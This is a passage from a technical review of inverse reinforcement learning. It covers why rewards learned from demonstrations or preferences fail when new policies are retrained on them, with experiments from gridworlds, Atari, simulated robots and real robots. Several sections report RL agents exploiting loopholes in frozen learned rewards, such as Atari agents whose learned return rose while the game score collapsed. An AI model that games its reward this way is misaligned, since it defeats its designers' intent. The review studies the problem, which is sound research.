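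The effect did not appear in a tabular task, a 10-by-10 grid where the agent starts in the lower left corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the lower right. As training time increased, both the co-trained and the fresh policies improved and then levelled off, with the fresh policies slightly ahead. The EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards grew after 400,000 steps, but fresh policies did not get significantly worse.

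To explain the difference, McKinney and colleagues suggest that in a small grid, the co-trained policy may become optimal for the current reward in every round, so a new policy performs the same. Otherwise, the policy explores too little and reward learning fails for both policies. The successful case resembles older IRL methods, which train the policy to completion. Narrow coverage may therefore be most harmful when the policy is only partly trained in each round.

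### The reward is spuriously high off the data

Missing data can leave a new policy without guidance or lead to high rewards for the wrong behaviour. McKinney and colleagues studied this in a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The true reward, which ranged from −1 to 10, encouraged the agent to stay in the inside room. Co-trained policies stayed there, so the data contained few visits to the outside room.

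The reward network received each cell as a separate input, with no information about which cells were neighbours. The input weights for a cell that never appears in the data receive no training signal, so the reward there depends heavily on the network's random initial values.

Across 20 seeds with a single reward network, some fresh policies did much better than their co-trained counterparts, and almost as many did much worse, with true returns close to zero. McKinney and colleagues then averaged the normalised outputs of five networks, each fitted to a different resample of the comparisons. With this ensemble, every fresh policy did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart. The co-trained policies' scores hardly changed, so reporting only those scores, as is usual, would have missed the improvement.

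To see why averaging helps, suppose the inside room has a learned reward of 10 and one of the five networks assigns 20 to an unvisited cell outside. A policy trained on that network alone would head for the cell. If the other four networks assign it 0, the average is 4, so the agent does better to stay inside. The highest learned reward in the grid did tend to be lower with the ensemble.

This experiment isolates the cause of failure better than the half-cheetah experiment does. McKinney and colleagues calculated the fresh policy directly from the learned reward instead of training it by trial and error, so poor exploration can't explain the low scores. The ensemble removed the failures by reducing errors in the reward, without giving the networks any data from new parts of the grid. This suggests that high rewards in the wrong places caused the failures. The researchers caution that ensembles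 may not solve the problem in larger tasks.

### The reward is right but too hard to optimise

A reward can have the right optimal policy and still fail to train a new policy. If the reward is zero everywhere except at a distant goal, for example, a random policy may never reach the goal and so never learn.

IRL does not favor rewards that are easy to learn from. The algorithm adjusts the reward using the difference between the expert's return and the policy's, and Sapora and colleagues point out that potential shaping does not affect this difference. Training can therefore produce a badly shaped reward as easily as a helpful one.

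A new policy can have a low true score because training failed to find a good policy for the learned reward, or because the learned reward has the wrong optimum. Comparing returns under the learned reward can help tell these apart. If the expert's runs have a higher learned return than the new policy's, a better policy for that reward exists and training has failed to find it. If the new policy has the higher learned return but the lower true return, the reward ranks bad behaviour above good behaviour.

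Longer training provides a similar check. If the reward is right but hard to optimize, the learned and true returns should eventually rise together. If its optimum is wrong, the learned return can keep rising while the true return falls. A plateau in both is ambiguous, because the policy may be stuck and never improve with more training.

Experimenters can also start from a better policy, such as a copy of the expert, and continue training it on the frozen reward. If its behaviour gets worse while its learned return rises, the reward's optimum is wrong. If its behaviour stays good, the earlier policy probably failed because good behaviour was hard to reach through training. This second result is weaker evidence, because there might be another policy with a higher learned return and worse behaviour that small improvements would not lead to.

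Sapora and colleagues saw gains from the evolved shaping term, which is direct evidence of an optimisation problem. But they added the term to a reward they had already repaired, so the gains do not show that the original GAIL-style reward had the right optimum.

### When a new agent exploits a frozen reward

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) learned rewards for nine video games while training agents that received expert demonstrations and feedback on pairs of short clips. In most experiments, a program generated the feedback from the game's true score, with up to 6,800 labels per run. The researchers then froze the reward from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

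In no game did the new agents do significantly better than agents trained alongside the reward, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. In these three games, the learned return rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, so the new agents had optimised the reward successfully and found behaviour that it wrongly favoured. Poor optimisation therefore doesn't explain the low scores, even though Ibarz and colleagues had chosen these games because they are hard to explore. The published curves show one run for each of the three games.

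When a co-trained agent found a loophole in the reward, clips of the new behaviour entered the comparisons, and the next update could lower their reward. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the game score during joint training, but persistent exploitation only after they froze the reward. The changing reward helped the co-trained policy in this case, but its final version mainly corrected the loopholes that one agent had found, so a new agent starting elsewhere could find others.

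Ibarz and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true scores on runs by successfully trained agents. When a program gave the feedback, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge. Despite the good agreement on those runs, a new agent still exploited the learned reward.

### Low error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how this can happen. It defines a policy's regret as the gap between the best possible true return and the policy's true return, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible true returns, so 0 is optimal and 1 is the worst possible. An error-regret mismatch occurs when a learned reward has low average error on its data distribution but its optimal policy has high regret.

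A learned reward can have low average error and still make a bad policy optimal. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and a bad policy uses only state-action pairs that make up less than 1% of the data. If the learned reward equals 1 on those pairs and is exactly right everywhere else, its average error is below 0.01. But the bad policy gets the highest possible reward at every step, so it is optimal under the learned reward even though its true return could be the worst possible.

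More accurate fitting can rule this out if the data include every combination of state and action. Fluri and colleagues prove that regret stays below a chosen limit L if the average error, as a share of the reward's range, is less than

((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of returns / range of rewards) × D_min × L,

where D_min is the share of the data for the rarest combination. Consider a 10-by-10 grid with four actions and perfectly even data. There are 400 combinations, so D_min is 1/400. The factor (1 − γ) times the ratio of the ranges is at most 1. To guarantee regret below 0.1, the average error must therefore be less than about 0.018% of the reward's range, even in this favourable case. In a realistic task the rarest combination would be much rarer, and if it never appears in the data, the guarantee disappears.

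Fluri and colleagues also prove that similar problems remain when training penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy, as is common in preference learning for language models.

These are worst-case results. A data distribution counts as unsafe if even one sufficiently accurate reward leads to a bad policy, however unlikely an algorithm is to learn that reward. In a LessWrong summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri (2025) notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case and leaves open how many observed failures have this cause. The theorem explains why low error is not enough, but it does not predict how often retraining will fail.

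### Which explanations hold for demonstrations?

The derivation for GAIL's discriminator and the changing reward in the L-shaped maze are strong evidence that rewards learned from demonstrations change as the policy trains. How much this contributes to failed retraining is less certain, because the experiments with resets and stored runs also changed coverage. Difficult optimisation is a better-supported cause, since adding only a shaping term to a demonstration-based reward improved new policies.

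The controlled evidence on narrow coverage and spurious rewards comes from preference learning, so applying it to IRL is an inference. The problem could be worse with demonstrations, because a good expert's runs contain almost no bad behaviour, whereas the comparisons in preference learning usually include segments from an untrained policy. Adversarial imitation also trains on the learner's own runs, which are poor at first, but an algorithm that uses only recent runs stops training on these poor runs as the policy improves. How long the algorithm keeps old runs may therefore matter as much as how many demonstrations it receives.

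The theory of error-regret mismatch applies less directly to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It assumes that the learned reward nearly equals the true one on the data, but demonstrations do not establish this, because an optimal expert behaves identically under any shaped version of the reward. An IRL reward can therefore be wrong both on and off the data.

The AIRL reward that failed in Gleave and colleagues' maze shows how hard it is to tell afterwards why a reward failed. New policies trained on one version of it scored about as badly as policies trained on a deliberately misleading reward. The AIRL reward may have had the wrong optimum, or poor shaping may have left the policies on the wrong side of the wall. True returns alone cannot distinguish these two explanations.

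## Do rewards transfer better when demonstrations come from several environments?

Rewards usually transfer better when demonstrations come from several environments, and the evidence is clearest in small problems where a computer can calculate the best policy exactly. In 2026, Villin and colleagues found that rewards learned from ten environments transferred better to unseen dynamics than rewards learned from one. The gain was larger when the algorithm chose which environments the expert demonstrated in. Earlier tests on simulated robots were less consistent. Using several environments helped on the hopper and the half-cheetah, but on the ant, policies trained with any of the learned rewards did worse than random ones.

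### What a second environment rules out

In the two-route example, the frozen advantage reward still favoured the left-hand route after a wall blocked it. An expert in the altered maze would go right, so a demonstration there would rule out that reward.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much a second environment eliminates. They start from a result that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch published in 2021. Take an expert that maximises its return plus a bonus for varied choices, and assign any value v(s) you like to each state. Exactly one reward then makes the expert's policy π optimal with those values:

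r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where λ weights the bonus and E averages over the next states. The last two terms are potential shaping with −v as the potential. In a grid of 100 cells, one environment therefore leaves 100 free numbers.

The same formula must hold for a second expert with the same reward, using that expert's own policy, values and dynamics. Setting the two expressions for r(s, a) equal gives one equation for each state-action pair, so 100 cells and four actions give 400 equations in 200 unknown values. If the two environments are identical, most of these equations are redundant and the 100 free numbers remain. If they differ enough, the only free number left is a constant added to the whole reward.

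Rolland and colleagues checked this condition on a 100-cell grid where the agent sometimes didn't move as intended. Two levels of noise, 0.2 and 0.4, were enough to recover, up to a constant, a reward that depended on both state and action. The condition also held for all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions.

Some tasks never meet this condition. If part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions, as the weather does, no number of experts can identify the reward. But a reward can transfer without being fully identified. In a 400-state grid with wind, demonstrations under four different wind patterns left the reward ambiguous, yet the recovered reward produced the optimal policy under a new pattern, and a fifth expert would have added nothing. These experiments gave the algorithm the experts' complete policies instead of a sample of their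 behaviour, so they confirm the mathematics but do not show how many demonstrations a learner would need.

### Goals the expert never had to visit

A new environment can also send the expert to places it would otherwise avoid. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) built a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. In a fixed maze, a good expert always walks to the nearest goal, so its demonstrations contain no evidence about the other two. If the nearest goal is blocked, the expert has to walk to another, and its demonstrations then show where that goal is.

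The algorithm keeps a set of candidate rewards that fit the demonstrations so far. It searches for the wall layout where a policy based on those demonstrations would lose the most, averaged over the candidates, and requests demonstrations there. After three layouts with two demonstrations each, it had located all three goals and all the lava strips. Neither three randomly generated layouts nor repeated demonstrations in one maze revealed all the goals.

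This benefit is wider coverage, which is separate from ruling out shaping. The experiments on preference learning suggested that narrow coverage is a common weakness of learned rewards.

### Continuous mazes and simulated robots

For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues extended AIRL to several environments. All environments share one state-only reward g, but each has its own policy and its own shaping term h, because the value of a state depends on the dynamics. To choose the next environment, the algorithm also learns a separate reward from each environment's demonstrations. It then picks the environment where a policy trained on the shared reward does worst under these separate rewards.

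The tests covered a continuous maze and four simulated robots. For each task, the experimenters made 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing, by adding walls to the maze or changing the robots' bodies and gravity. Every method received 50 demonstrations. For the versions trained on several environments, these came from ten mazes or five variants of a robot. For the others, all 50 came from the unmodified environment. The experimenters then used PPO to train a new policy on each learned reward in each test environment. They ran the cloned, GAIL and RIME policies there without retraining.

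The table shows average true returns in the test environments, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. RIME is a method for learning one policy from several experts.

| Method | Demonstrations from | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward | Chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 | −86 |
| AIRL reward | Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 | −95 |
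| AIRL reward | One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 | −97 |
| RIME policy | Random environments | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 | −45 |
| GAIL policy | One environment | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 | 75 |
| Cloned policy | One environment | 22 | −6 or 27 | −14 | 130 | 69 |

The two values for the cloned hopper policy come from the main text and the appendix, which disagree.

On the hopper and half-cheetah, rewards learned from several environments clearly beat the reward learned from one, but choosing the environments carefully worked no better than picking them at random. In the maze task, demonstrations from several random mazes led to almost the same test score as demonstrations from a single maze, and only carefully chosen mazes improved on it. The evidence that variety helps therefore comes from different tasks than the evidence that careful choice helps.

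More demonstrations from the same maze did not make up for the lack of variety. AIRL hardly improved with more demonstrations, while the version that chose its environments rose to about 65% of the expert's level after 25 demonstrations and then levelled off. The learned rewards may explain the difference. The task was to collect several targets in any order, but AIRL's reward favoured the expert's order of right, middle, left. If a wall blocked the right-hand target, the reward penalised the agent for collecting the others. The reward learned from chosen mazes did not favour any order.

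Learned rewards did poorly on the swimmer and the ant. Policies copied from the unmodified swimmer scored above the expert level in the altered versions, so the changes to the body and gravity required little new behaviour. Retraining on a learned reward lowered performance. On the ant, copied policies reached about 70% of the expert's level, while fresh policies trained on the learned rewards did worse than random ones. Demonstrations from additional environments did not fix this failure. The fresh policies also did worse than random on average in the environments available for demonstrations, which included the unmodified ant, so the change in dynamics is unlikely to be the main cause. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that AIRL is known to fail on the standard ant, and that Fu and colleagues had used a modified one.

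### Choosing environments by what they reveal

Villin and colleagues returned to small problems so they could control how much the environments differed. Their algorithm estimates how much the expert's behaviour in an environment would change if the reward changed slightly. If the behaviour would stay the same, demonstrations in that environment can't distinguish the original reward from the changed one. The algorithm adds up the information from the demonstrations so far, then chooses the environment where the expert's next demonstration would provide the most missing information.

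To compare environments, the experimenters looked at the reward changes that don't affect behavior in each one. These changes form a subspace, and the angles between two such subspaces measure how differently the environments constrain the reward. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect behavior in any environment. According to Villin and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2024 that if the second-smallest angle is large enough, demonstrations from both environments yield a reward that transfers to any dynamics. If even the largest angle is small, a reward learned in one environment works well in the other.

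Using these angles, Villin and colleagues assembled four kinds of set, each with ten environments of 20 states and 5 actions:

- equivalent environments, which reveal exactly the same things about the reward;
- similar ones, between which rewards transfer well;
- uniformly diverse ones, between which rewards transfer about equally poorly;
- arbitrarily diverse ones, where some pairs are close and others far apart.

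Each method received 100 demonstrations, one at a time. The experimenters ran the experiment with 20 random seeds and tested the results in 1,000 unseen environments. For methods that learn a reward, they computed the optimal policy for that reward in each environment. The score is the largest loss in any of the 1,000 environments, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

| Method | Demonstrations from | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
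|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, actively chosen throughout | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, in turn at first, then chosen | Several | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, 2022 environment design | Several | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

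In the uniformly diverse set, moving from one environment to ten cut the loss of IRL by more than 80%. How the environments were chosen made little difference, and the active algorithm came close to taking them in turn anyway. In the arbitrarily diverse set, taking the environments in turn cut the loss by only about 20%, while active choice nearly halved it. The active algorithm concentrated on environments that resembled many of the others and on the most isolated one, which revealed things about the reward that no other did.

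With demonstrations from a single environment, copying the policy beat learning a reward in both columns. In the arbitrarily diverse set, cloning from one environment came within half a point of IRL with all ten environments in turn. These results count against the usual argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. The comparison was fair to IRL, which had the advantage of a new optimal policy in every test environment, while the cloned policy stayed the same.

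One possible reason is that a policy optimised for a flawed reward favours actions that the reward wrongly scores highly. The cloned policy repeats actions that were good in the old environment, and some of those were good because of their immediate reward, which is the same under any dynamics. The measure may also contribute, because it takes the worst result from 1,000 environments. One very bad outcome therefore outweighs 999 good ones, and an average might rank the two methods differently.

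GAIL's loss of 96.06 is consistent with earlier experimental findings about its discriminator. Villin and colleagues describe only cloning and RIME as running a single policy in every environment, so GAIL's score appears to come from policies optimised for its discriminator.

When the environments were equivalent, all the imitation and reward learning methods performed about equally well in the environments available for demonstrations. Using several environments gave no advantage. As a control, this result suggests that the gaps in the other sets came from differences between environments and not from some methods being better learners in general.

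The angles explain the results less well than the theory suggests. The target for the second angle in the uniformly diverse sets was about 0.79 radians, but the reported average is 0.03, compared with 0.57 in the arbitrarily diverse sets. Yet the rewards learned from the uniformly diverse sets transferred best. Either the published average is wrong or the second angle alone is a poor guide to transfer from 100 demonstrations.

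Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. The proof requires an initial phase of taking turns, but in the experiments the algorithm did better without it. Devoting a third of the demonstrations to this phase raised the loss in the arbitrarily diverse sets by about 15%.

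A variant that selected all 100 environments before the expert gave any demonstrations reached a loss of 12.64 in the arbitrarily diverse column, practically the same as active choice. This would suit a laboratory that can book a demonstrator only once. In mazes, however, selecting environments in advance did worse than taking turns.

### Why an unsolvable maze can be informative

The maze experiments used 7-by-7 grids with three goals, and the agent earned a reward for waiting at a goal. Villin and colleagues generated sets of 100 mazes, ranging from nearly empty to having every goal walled off. About a third of the mazes had no solution. With active choice of mazes, 20 demonstrations brought the worst-case loss down to the level that taking turns reached with 100, one from each maze.

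The algorithm often chose mazes that no one could solve. The modelled expert gets a bonus for varied choices, so it moves at random when it can't reach any goal and has open space around it. The algorithm can then infer that all the squares within reach are worth the same. One such demonstration rules out many incorrect candidate rewards, such as ones that rise along the corridor to a goal.

An unsolvable maze can yield information, because an expert that is free to move shows what it is indifferent to. Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that such mazes yield none, which is true of one of the continuous mazes they built, where the agent can't move and every policy looks the same.

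### Learning one robust policy instead

*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) proposes RIME, which uses demonstrations from several environments to train a single policy instead of learning the experts' reward. The policy trains in several versions of the environment, for example with gravity at 50%, 100% and 150% of normal, and imitates the experts from all of them. Separate discriminators compare its behaviour in each version with each expert's. The resulting policy is meant to cope with intermediate conditions.

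RIME avoids the retraining behind every reward-based score in the two tables. Those scores required training a new policy for each test environment, which takes a simulator or a full description of that environment. RIME needs neither once its policy is trained, which matters if the target is a real machine.

A single policy can't take different actions in the same state depending on the dynamics unless it can detect them. In a maze with a movable wall, the experts turn different ways, and a compromise between them may be worse than either. The results follow this pattern. RIME matched the learned rewards on the hopper and came close to them in the uniformly diverse set, with a loss of 4.91 against about 3. In the continuous maze it did worse than a random policy, and in the arbitrarily diverse set it did no better than IRL from one environment. It also did badly on the half-cheetah and swimmer,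 which Kleine Buening and colleagues attribute to larger differences between environments than in the original RIME study. They ran the RIME baseline themselves and report that they tried to tune it.

### Using target data that contain no demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can demonstrate in a second environment, but ordinary records from it exist. Hao and colleagues studied this case in a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. They changed how patients respond in the target environment and took expert demonstrations only from the source. The algorithm also received records of what happened after each treatment in the target, without rewards. To resolve the ambiguity of the reward, they assumed its value for giving no treatment in each state.

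The joint method learns the reward and solves the target problem together, rather than fixing the reward first, so that errors in fitting the source data do less damage in the target. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, it reduced the squared error in the estimated values of target states from 83.38 to 6.74, but the resulting policy's loss barely changed, from 0.171 to 0.168.

A third variant started from the frozen reward's solution and then corrected it. Its policy loss was also 0.168, although its reward had a squared error of 18.62, compared with 5.63 for the frozen reward and 4.76 for the joint method. Better estimates of the reward and the values made little difference to the policy here. More informative demonstrations might have made more difference, but the experiment did not vary the number of source environments.

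### Small problems and ideal experts

In the tabular experiments of Villin and colleagues, the reward is a table with one entry for each state and action, which the theory treats as a linear function. The table can represent the true reward exactly, and the solver always finds the optimal policy for the reward it is given. This rules out two of the proposed reasons why fresh policies fail: a network that extrapolates badly and a reward that is too hard to optimise. The results therefore isolate the ambiguity of the reward and show that variety in the environments reduces it. They don't show that variety would fix a neural reward that fails in its own source environment, and the ant results suggest that it may not. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work and suggest applying their method to the last layer of a neural network.

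The 2022 and 2026 experiments also share two authors, Villin and Dimitrakakis, so the comparison between their selection methods is not an independent test. Both methods assume the experimenter can simulate every candidate environment before asking for a demonstration, which is reasonable for a driving simulator but less so for a factory floor.

All the experts were computer-generated and optimal or nearly optimal for the true reward. In the 2026 experiments, the algorithm was also given how random the expert's choices were. Villin and colleagues prove that a slightly suboptimal expert adds an error proportional to its suboptimality, and that more demonstrations can't remove this error. The inference from unsolvable mazes depends especially on the model of the expert. A person who can't reach any goal may simply stop, and an algorithm that assumes random wandering could then infer a reward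 for staying in that spot.

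## What has been tested on robots and between simulation and reality?

In 2016, a real robot arm reused a learned reward to place a plate in a rack, but failed to do the same for pouring almonds into a cup. Robots that plan over a map of the ground have done better, including a four-legged robot that crossed difficult terrain with a reward learned on easier terrain. Reward transfer between different bodies has succeeded in simulation. Other robotics results that look like reward transfer involve copying or improving a trained policy, which tests the reward less severely or not at all.

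Part of the confusion is that researchers use the word "transfer" for four different things:

- training a policy in simulation and running it on a real robot;
- learning a reward in simulation and training a policy on it on a real robot;
- learning a reward from one body and training a policy on it for another;
- learning a reward for some tasks or scenes and reusing it for new ones.

Running a simulation-trained policy on hardware is policy transfer. It doesn't test the learned reward, because the robot no longer uses that reward. The other three do test it if someone uses the learned reward to train or plan a new policy.

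Hardware tests also need a different kind of score, because nobody has a formula for the true reward of a task like placing a plate gently. Experimenters count successes or measure times instead, and they usually have no oracle.

### Pouring almonds with a frozen cost

In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) taught a PR2 research robot two tasks by guiding its arm by hand. One was to put a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. The other was to pour almonds from one cup into another, using the robot's camera to find the target cup. The appendix lists 20 demonstrations for the plate task and 30 for the almond task, while the main text gives 25 to 30 for both.

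The method learns a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. It alternates between updating the cost and updating the controller, as AIRL later did. The robot runs its current controller, then the algorithm adjusts the cost using all the runs so far and changes the controller slightly to lower the new cost. Each run lasted five seconds, and cost learning needed 90 runs for the plate and up to 130 for the almonds.

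The adjustment reduces the following quantity:

average cost of the demonstrations + log Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over every possible run. The first term lowers the cost of what the expert did. The second raises the cost of everything else, especially runs that look cheap. Nobody can add up every possible run, so the algorithm estimates Z from the runs it has, giving more weight to those that the controllers were unlikely to produce. If the cost network wrongly gives a low cost to a movement that the robot has never tried, the estimate misses it and nothing corrects the mistake.

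After learning the cost, Finn and colleagues also froze it and optimised new policies on it. They compared both kinds of policy with relative entropy IRL, an older method that estimates Z from a fixed set of runs.

| Task | Policy from cost learning | New policy on the frozen cost | Relative entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate into rack | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pouring almonds | 84.7% | 34% | 10% |

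The plate task counted as a success if the plate ended up unbroken in the right slot. The pouring score is the share of 15 almonds that landed in the cup, so the new policies poured in about five almonds and the co-trained ones nearly thirteen.

The missing oracle matters little here, because the co-trained policy's score shows that the arm and the training method can do the task. A hand-written cost function would also have been a poor oracle. When Finn and colleagues tried one for the dish rack, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate.

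The pouring result resembles the one that Gleave and colleagues found in a maze four years later, where the co-trained policy did well and new ones did badly. But the robot policies differed both in whether they were co-trained with the cost and in whether the cost could adapt to the cup's new position. The co-trained policy came from running cost learning with the cup in that position, while the other policy used a fixed cost learned beforehand. The paper reports no score for new policies with the cup in its original position, which would separate the two effects.

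Finn and colleagues believe that their learned costs "tend to explain the demonstrations only locally". The demonstrations cover a small part of the ways the task can vary, and runs at a new cup position give the algorithm more information about what separates success from failure. For hard tasks, they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost.

The failure occurred even though the method had two features that later studies linked to better transfer. It kept all its old runs, which brought learned rewards closer to the true one in the EvIL experiments, and the learned part of its cost depended only on the state, with a fixed penalty for large torques. One possible reason is that the robot started from a controller fitted to the demonstrations, so even its oldest runs looked roughly like the expert's and didn't include the bad runs needed to widen coverage.

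Finn and colleagues also tried to make the cost easier to optimise. They penalised sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a run, and demonstrations whose cost didn't fall steadily towards the end. Without the first penalty, a simulated arm failed to insert a peg into a hole. This supports the view that a learned reward can be hard to train on, although the test measured policies produced during cost learning rather than new ones.

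### Why replanning worked on rough ground

Some field robots had reused learned rewards on new terrain years earlier. In 2007, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng learned a reward for LittleDog, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, on fairly easy terrain and tested it on much harder terrain (*Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*). The robot first planned a path for its body, then chose footsteps along it.

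The reward was a weighted sum of features such as the slope and roughness of the ground under each foot, and the size of the triangle formed by the three feet that stay on the ground. The algorithm learned the weights from one complete body path across the easy terrain and 20 corrections to single footsteps, which together took about ten minutes to collect. The table shows how long the robot took to cross each terrain.

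| Advice used for learning | Easy terrain | Hard terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.03 s | 35.25 s |
| Footsteps only | 33.46 s | 45.70 s |
| Path only | Fell | Fell |
| No learning | 40.25 s | Fell |

This is close to a retraining test, with planning in place of training, and it includes a control in the source environment, which many simulated studies lack. With both kinds of advice, the reward worked on both the old and new terrain. With the path alone, the robot fell even on the easy terrain, which it could cross without any learning, so the problem did not start with the hard terrain. The times are reported without a measure of spread, and it is unclear how many crossings each one represents.

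Kolter and colleagues had earlier spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand, and none of their attempts did significantly better than the learned one. The comparison is informal, but a hand-tuned controller is a more demanding baseline than a robot with no learning.

Off-road vehicles provide evidence over longer distances. Nathan Ratliff and colleagues developed maximum margin planning, which adjusts the penalties a route planner assigns to different kinds of ground until the planner ranks the routes a person demonstrated above the alternatives. *Solving Real Problems on a Real System*, a web page about this work, describes a planner that searched for paths through dense vegetation after being trained on "stealthy" routes. Researchers then applied the method to Crusher, a large autonomous vehicle, using example paths people had driven by remote control.

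In *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (2008), Silver, Bagnell and Stentz learned such costs from overhead data and tested them during more than 300 kilometres of autonomous driving through natural terrain. The distance is good evidence that the costs were usable on ground without demonstrations, but it does not by itself show that they were better than costs an engineer would have chosen. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (2010), by the same three researchers, describes the cost function as the link between Crusher's perception and its planning. Later work on learned off-road costs includes *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023).

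Several conditions made these tasks easier than the disabled ant or the pouring arm, and the most important may be the planner. LittleDog had a map of the terrain, so it could use value iteration to calculate the best body path for any reward and then search five footsteps ahead. A policy that learns by trial and error might never find good behaviour for the same reward.

The learning algorithm also used this planner. In each round, it chose weights that fitted the advice so far, calculated the best body path under them, and checked whether that path scored better than the expert's by more than an allowed margin. If so, it added the path as a counterexample and chose new weights. It stopped only when no counterexample remained, so the final reward had already passed a planning test on the training terrain. GAIL and AIRL skip this check because they change the policy only slightly between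 updates.

The features account for much of the transfer to new ground. Suppose a foothold loses 5 points for each centimetre of unevenness and 1 point for each centimetre from the ideal position. On terrain the robot has never crossed, a flat foothold 4 centimetres from the ideal position loses 4 points, and one in the ideal position with a 1-centimetre bump loses 5, so the robot chooses the flat one. The robot applies the same weights to its measurements of any new terrain. A neural network that reads raw coordinates is not guaranteed to make the same trade-off in places it has never seen.

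Kolter and colleagues also left less to be learned by programming in the robot's joint limits and forbidding collisions outright, so the reward only had to rank the remaining footholds. The robot's body stayed the same, and the planner received the new terrain directly from the map.

Finally, the footstep corrections provided a kind of information that demonstrations don't. A correction says that one reachable foothold is better than the others, which the algorithm treats as

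R(chosen foothold) ≥ R(any other reachable foothold).

This constrains the reward itself, whereas an optimal path constrains only the total reward along it and so cannot determine potential shaping. The footstep corrections are closer to the comparisons used in preference learning. On the easy terrain, they alone produced a time within three seconds of the full method's.

A robot's crossing time depends on the whole system, not just the reward. *The Stanford LittleDog* (Kolter and Ng, 2010) describes a later system for crossing terrain the robot had not seen beforehand, and gives rapid recovery and replanning as much prominence as learning. A robot that can recover from a bad step will tolerate some errors in the reward.

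### From three simulated bodies to a fourth

Changing a robot's body can make policy transfer impossible. For example, a policy for a stick that pushes objects has no command for closing a gripper's fingers. A reward based on camera images can still apply to both robots.

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a simulated two-dimensional sweeping task. An agent had to push three objects into a marked zone, and was scored on the share of them there at the end. The agent had one of four bodies: a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two arms. The long stick could sweep all three objects at once, while the gripper often moved them one by one and took more than twice as long on average.

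Each body provided 1,000 successful demonstrations as videos, without a record of the actions. The researchers trained an image network to place frames from similar stages of the task close together, whichever body they showed. Training works as follows:

1. Choose a frame from one video, such as frame 40, where two objects are in the zone.
2. Find the closest match in another video, using a weighted average of its frames.
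3. Look for the closest match to that average back in the first video.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared distance between the frame it returns to and frame 40.

If the network confuses frames showing one object in the zone with frames showing two, the return trip tends to end at the wrong frame. Nobody has to label which frames correspond.

The network, φ, turns each image into a list of 32 numbers. The goal g is the average of these lists over the last frames of all the demonstrations, and the reward is

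r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖²/κ,

where κ is a constant that keeps the numbers in a convenient range. The agent therefore loses less reward the closer the scene looks to a finished one. The reward depends only on the state, and since the researchers train it entirely on recorded videos, there is no co-trained policy.

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL by leaving out one body, training the network on the other three, freezing it, and then training a policy for the missing body with SAC. They repeated this for all four bodies, with five random seeds and 50 test episodes each. They compared each result with policies trained on other learned rewards, including one from a classifier that recognises final frames. The policies trained on XIRL's reward learned to sweep significantly better than those trained on the other rewards.

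They also trained policies for bodies that appeared in the videos, and these policies again needed less practice with XIRL's reward than with the other learned rewards. The study therefore includes both parts of a complete test, retraining with a familiar body and with a new one. It reports the results as learning curves, so it is harder to state what share of an oracle's score the policies reached than it is for the ant.

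In some cases, policies learned faster from XIRL's reward than from the true one. XIRL's reward gives the agent feedback at every step, while the true reward arrives only at the end of an episode, so the faster learning may reflect more frequent feedback rather than greater accuracy.

The test also suited this kind of reward. All successful runs end with the same three objects in the same zone, so an average final image makes sense as a goal. It would make less sense for tasks such as running, which has no final scene, or tasks where the manner of moving matters. The 3,000 videos, from three bodies that work in different ways, also cover many more situations than a few runs by a single expert.

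In a second test, Zakka and colleagues learned a reward from real videos of people pushing an object and used it to train a simulated robot arm. The arm needed less practice with this reward than with the environment's own reward or with an earlier method for learning from human videos. The comparison with the earlier method is less reliable because they took its results from its original paper, which used a different version of SAC.

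This result is a transfer from reality to simulation, the opposite of the usual direction. Zakka and colleagues state that they had not yet trained a policy on a real robot. The EvIL experiments with altered limb lengths also took place only in simulation. Zakka and colleagues did release recordings of nine different bodies doing a real manipulation task, which other groups can use to evaluate rewards.

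### A dog's gait on a real robot

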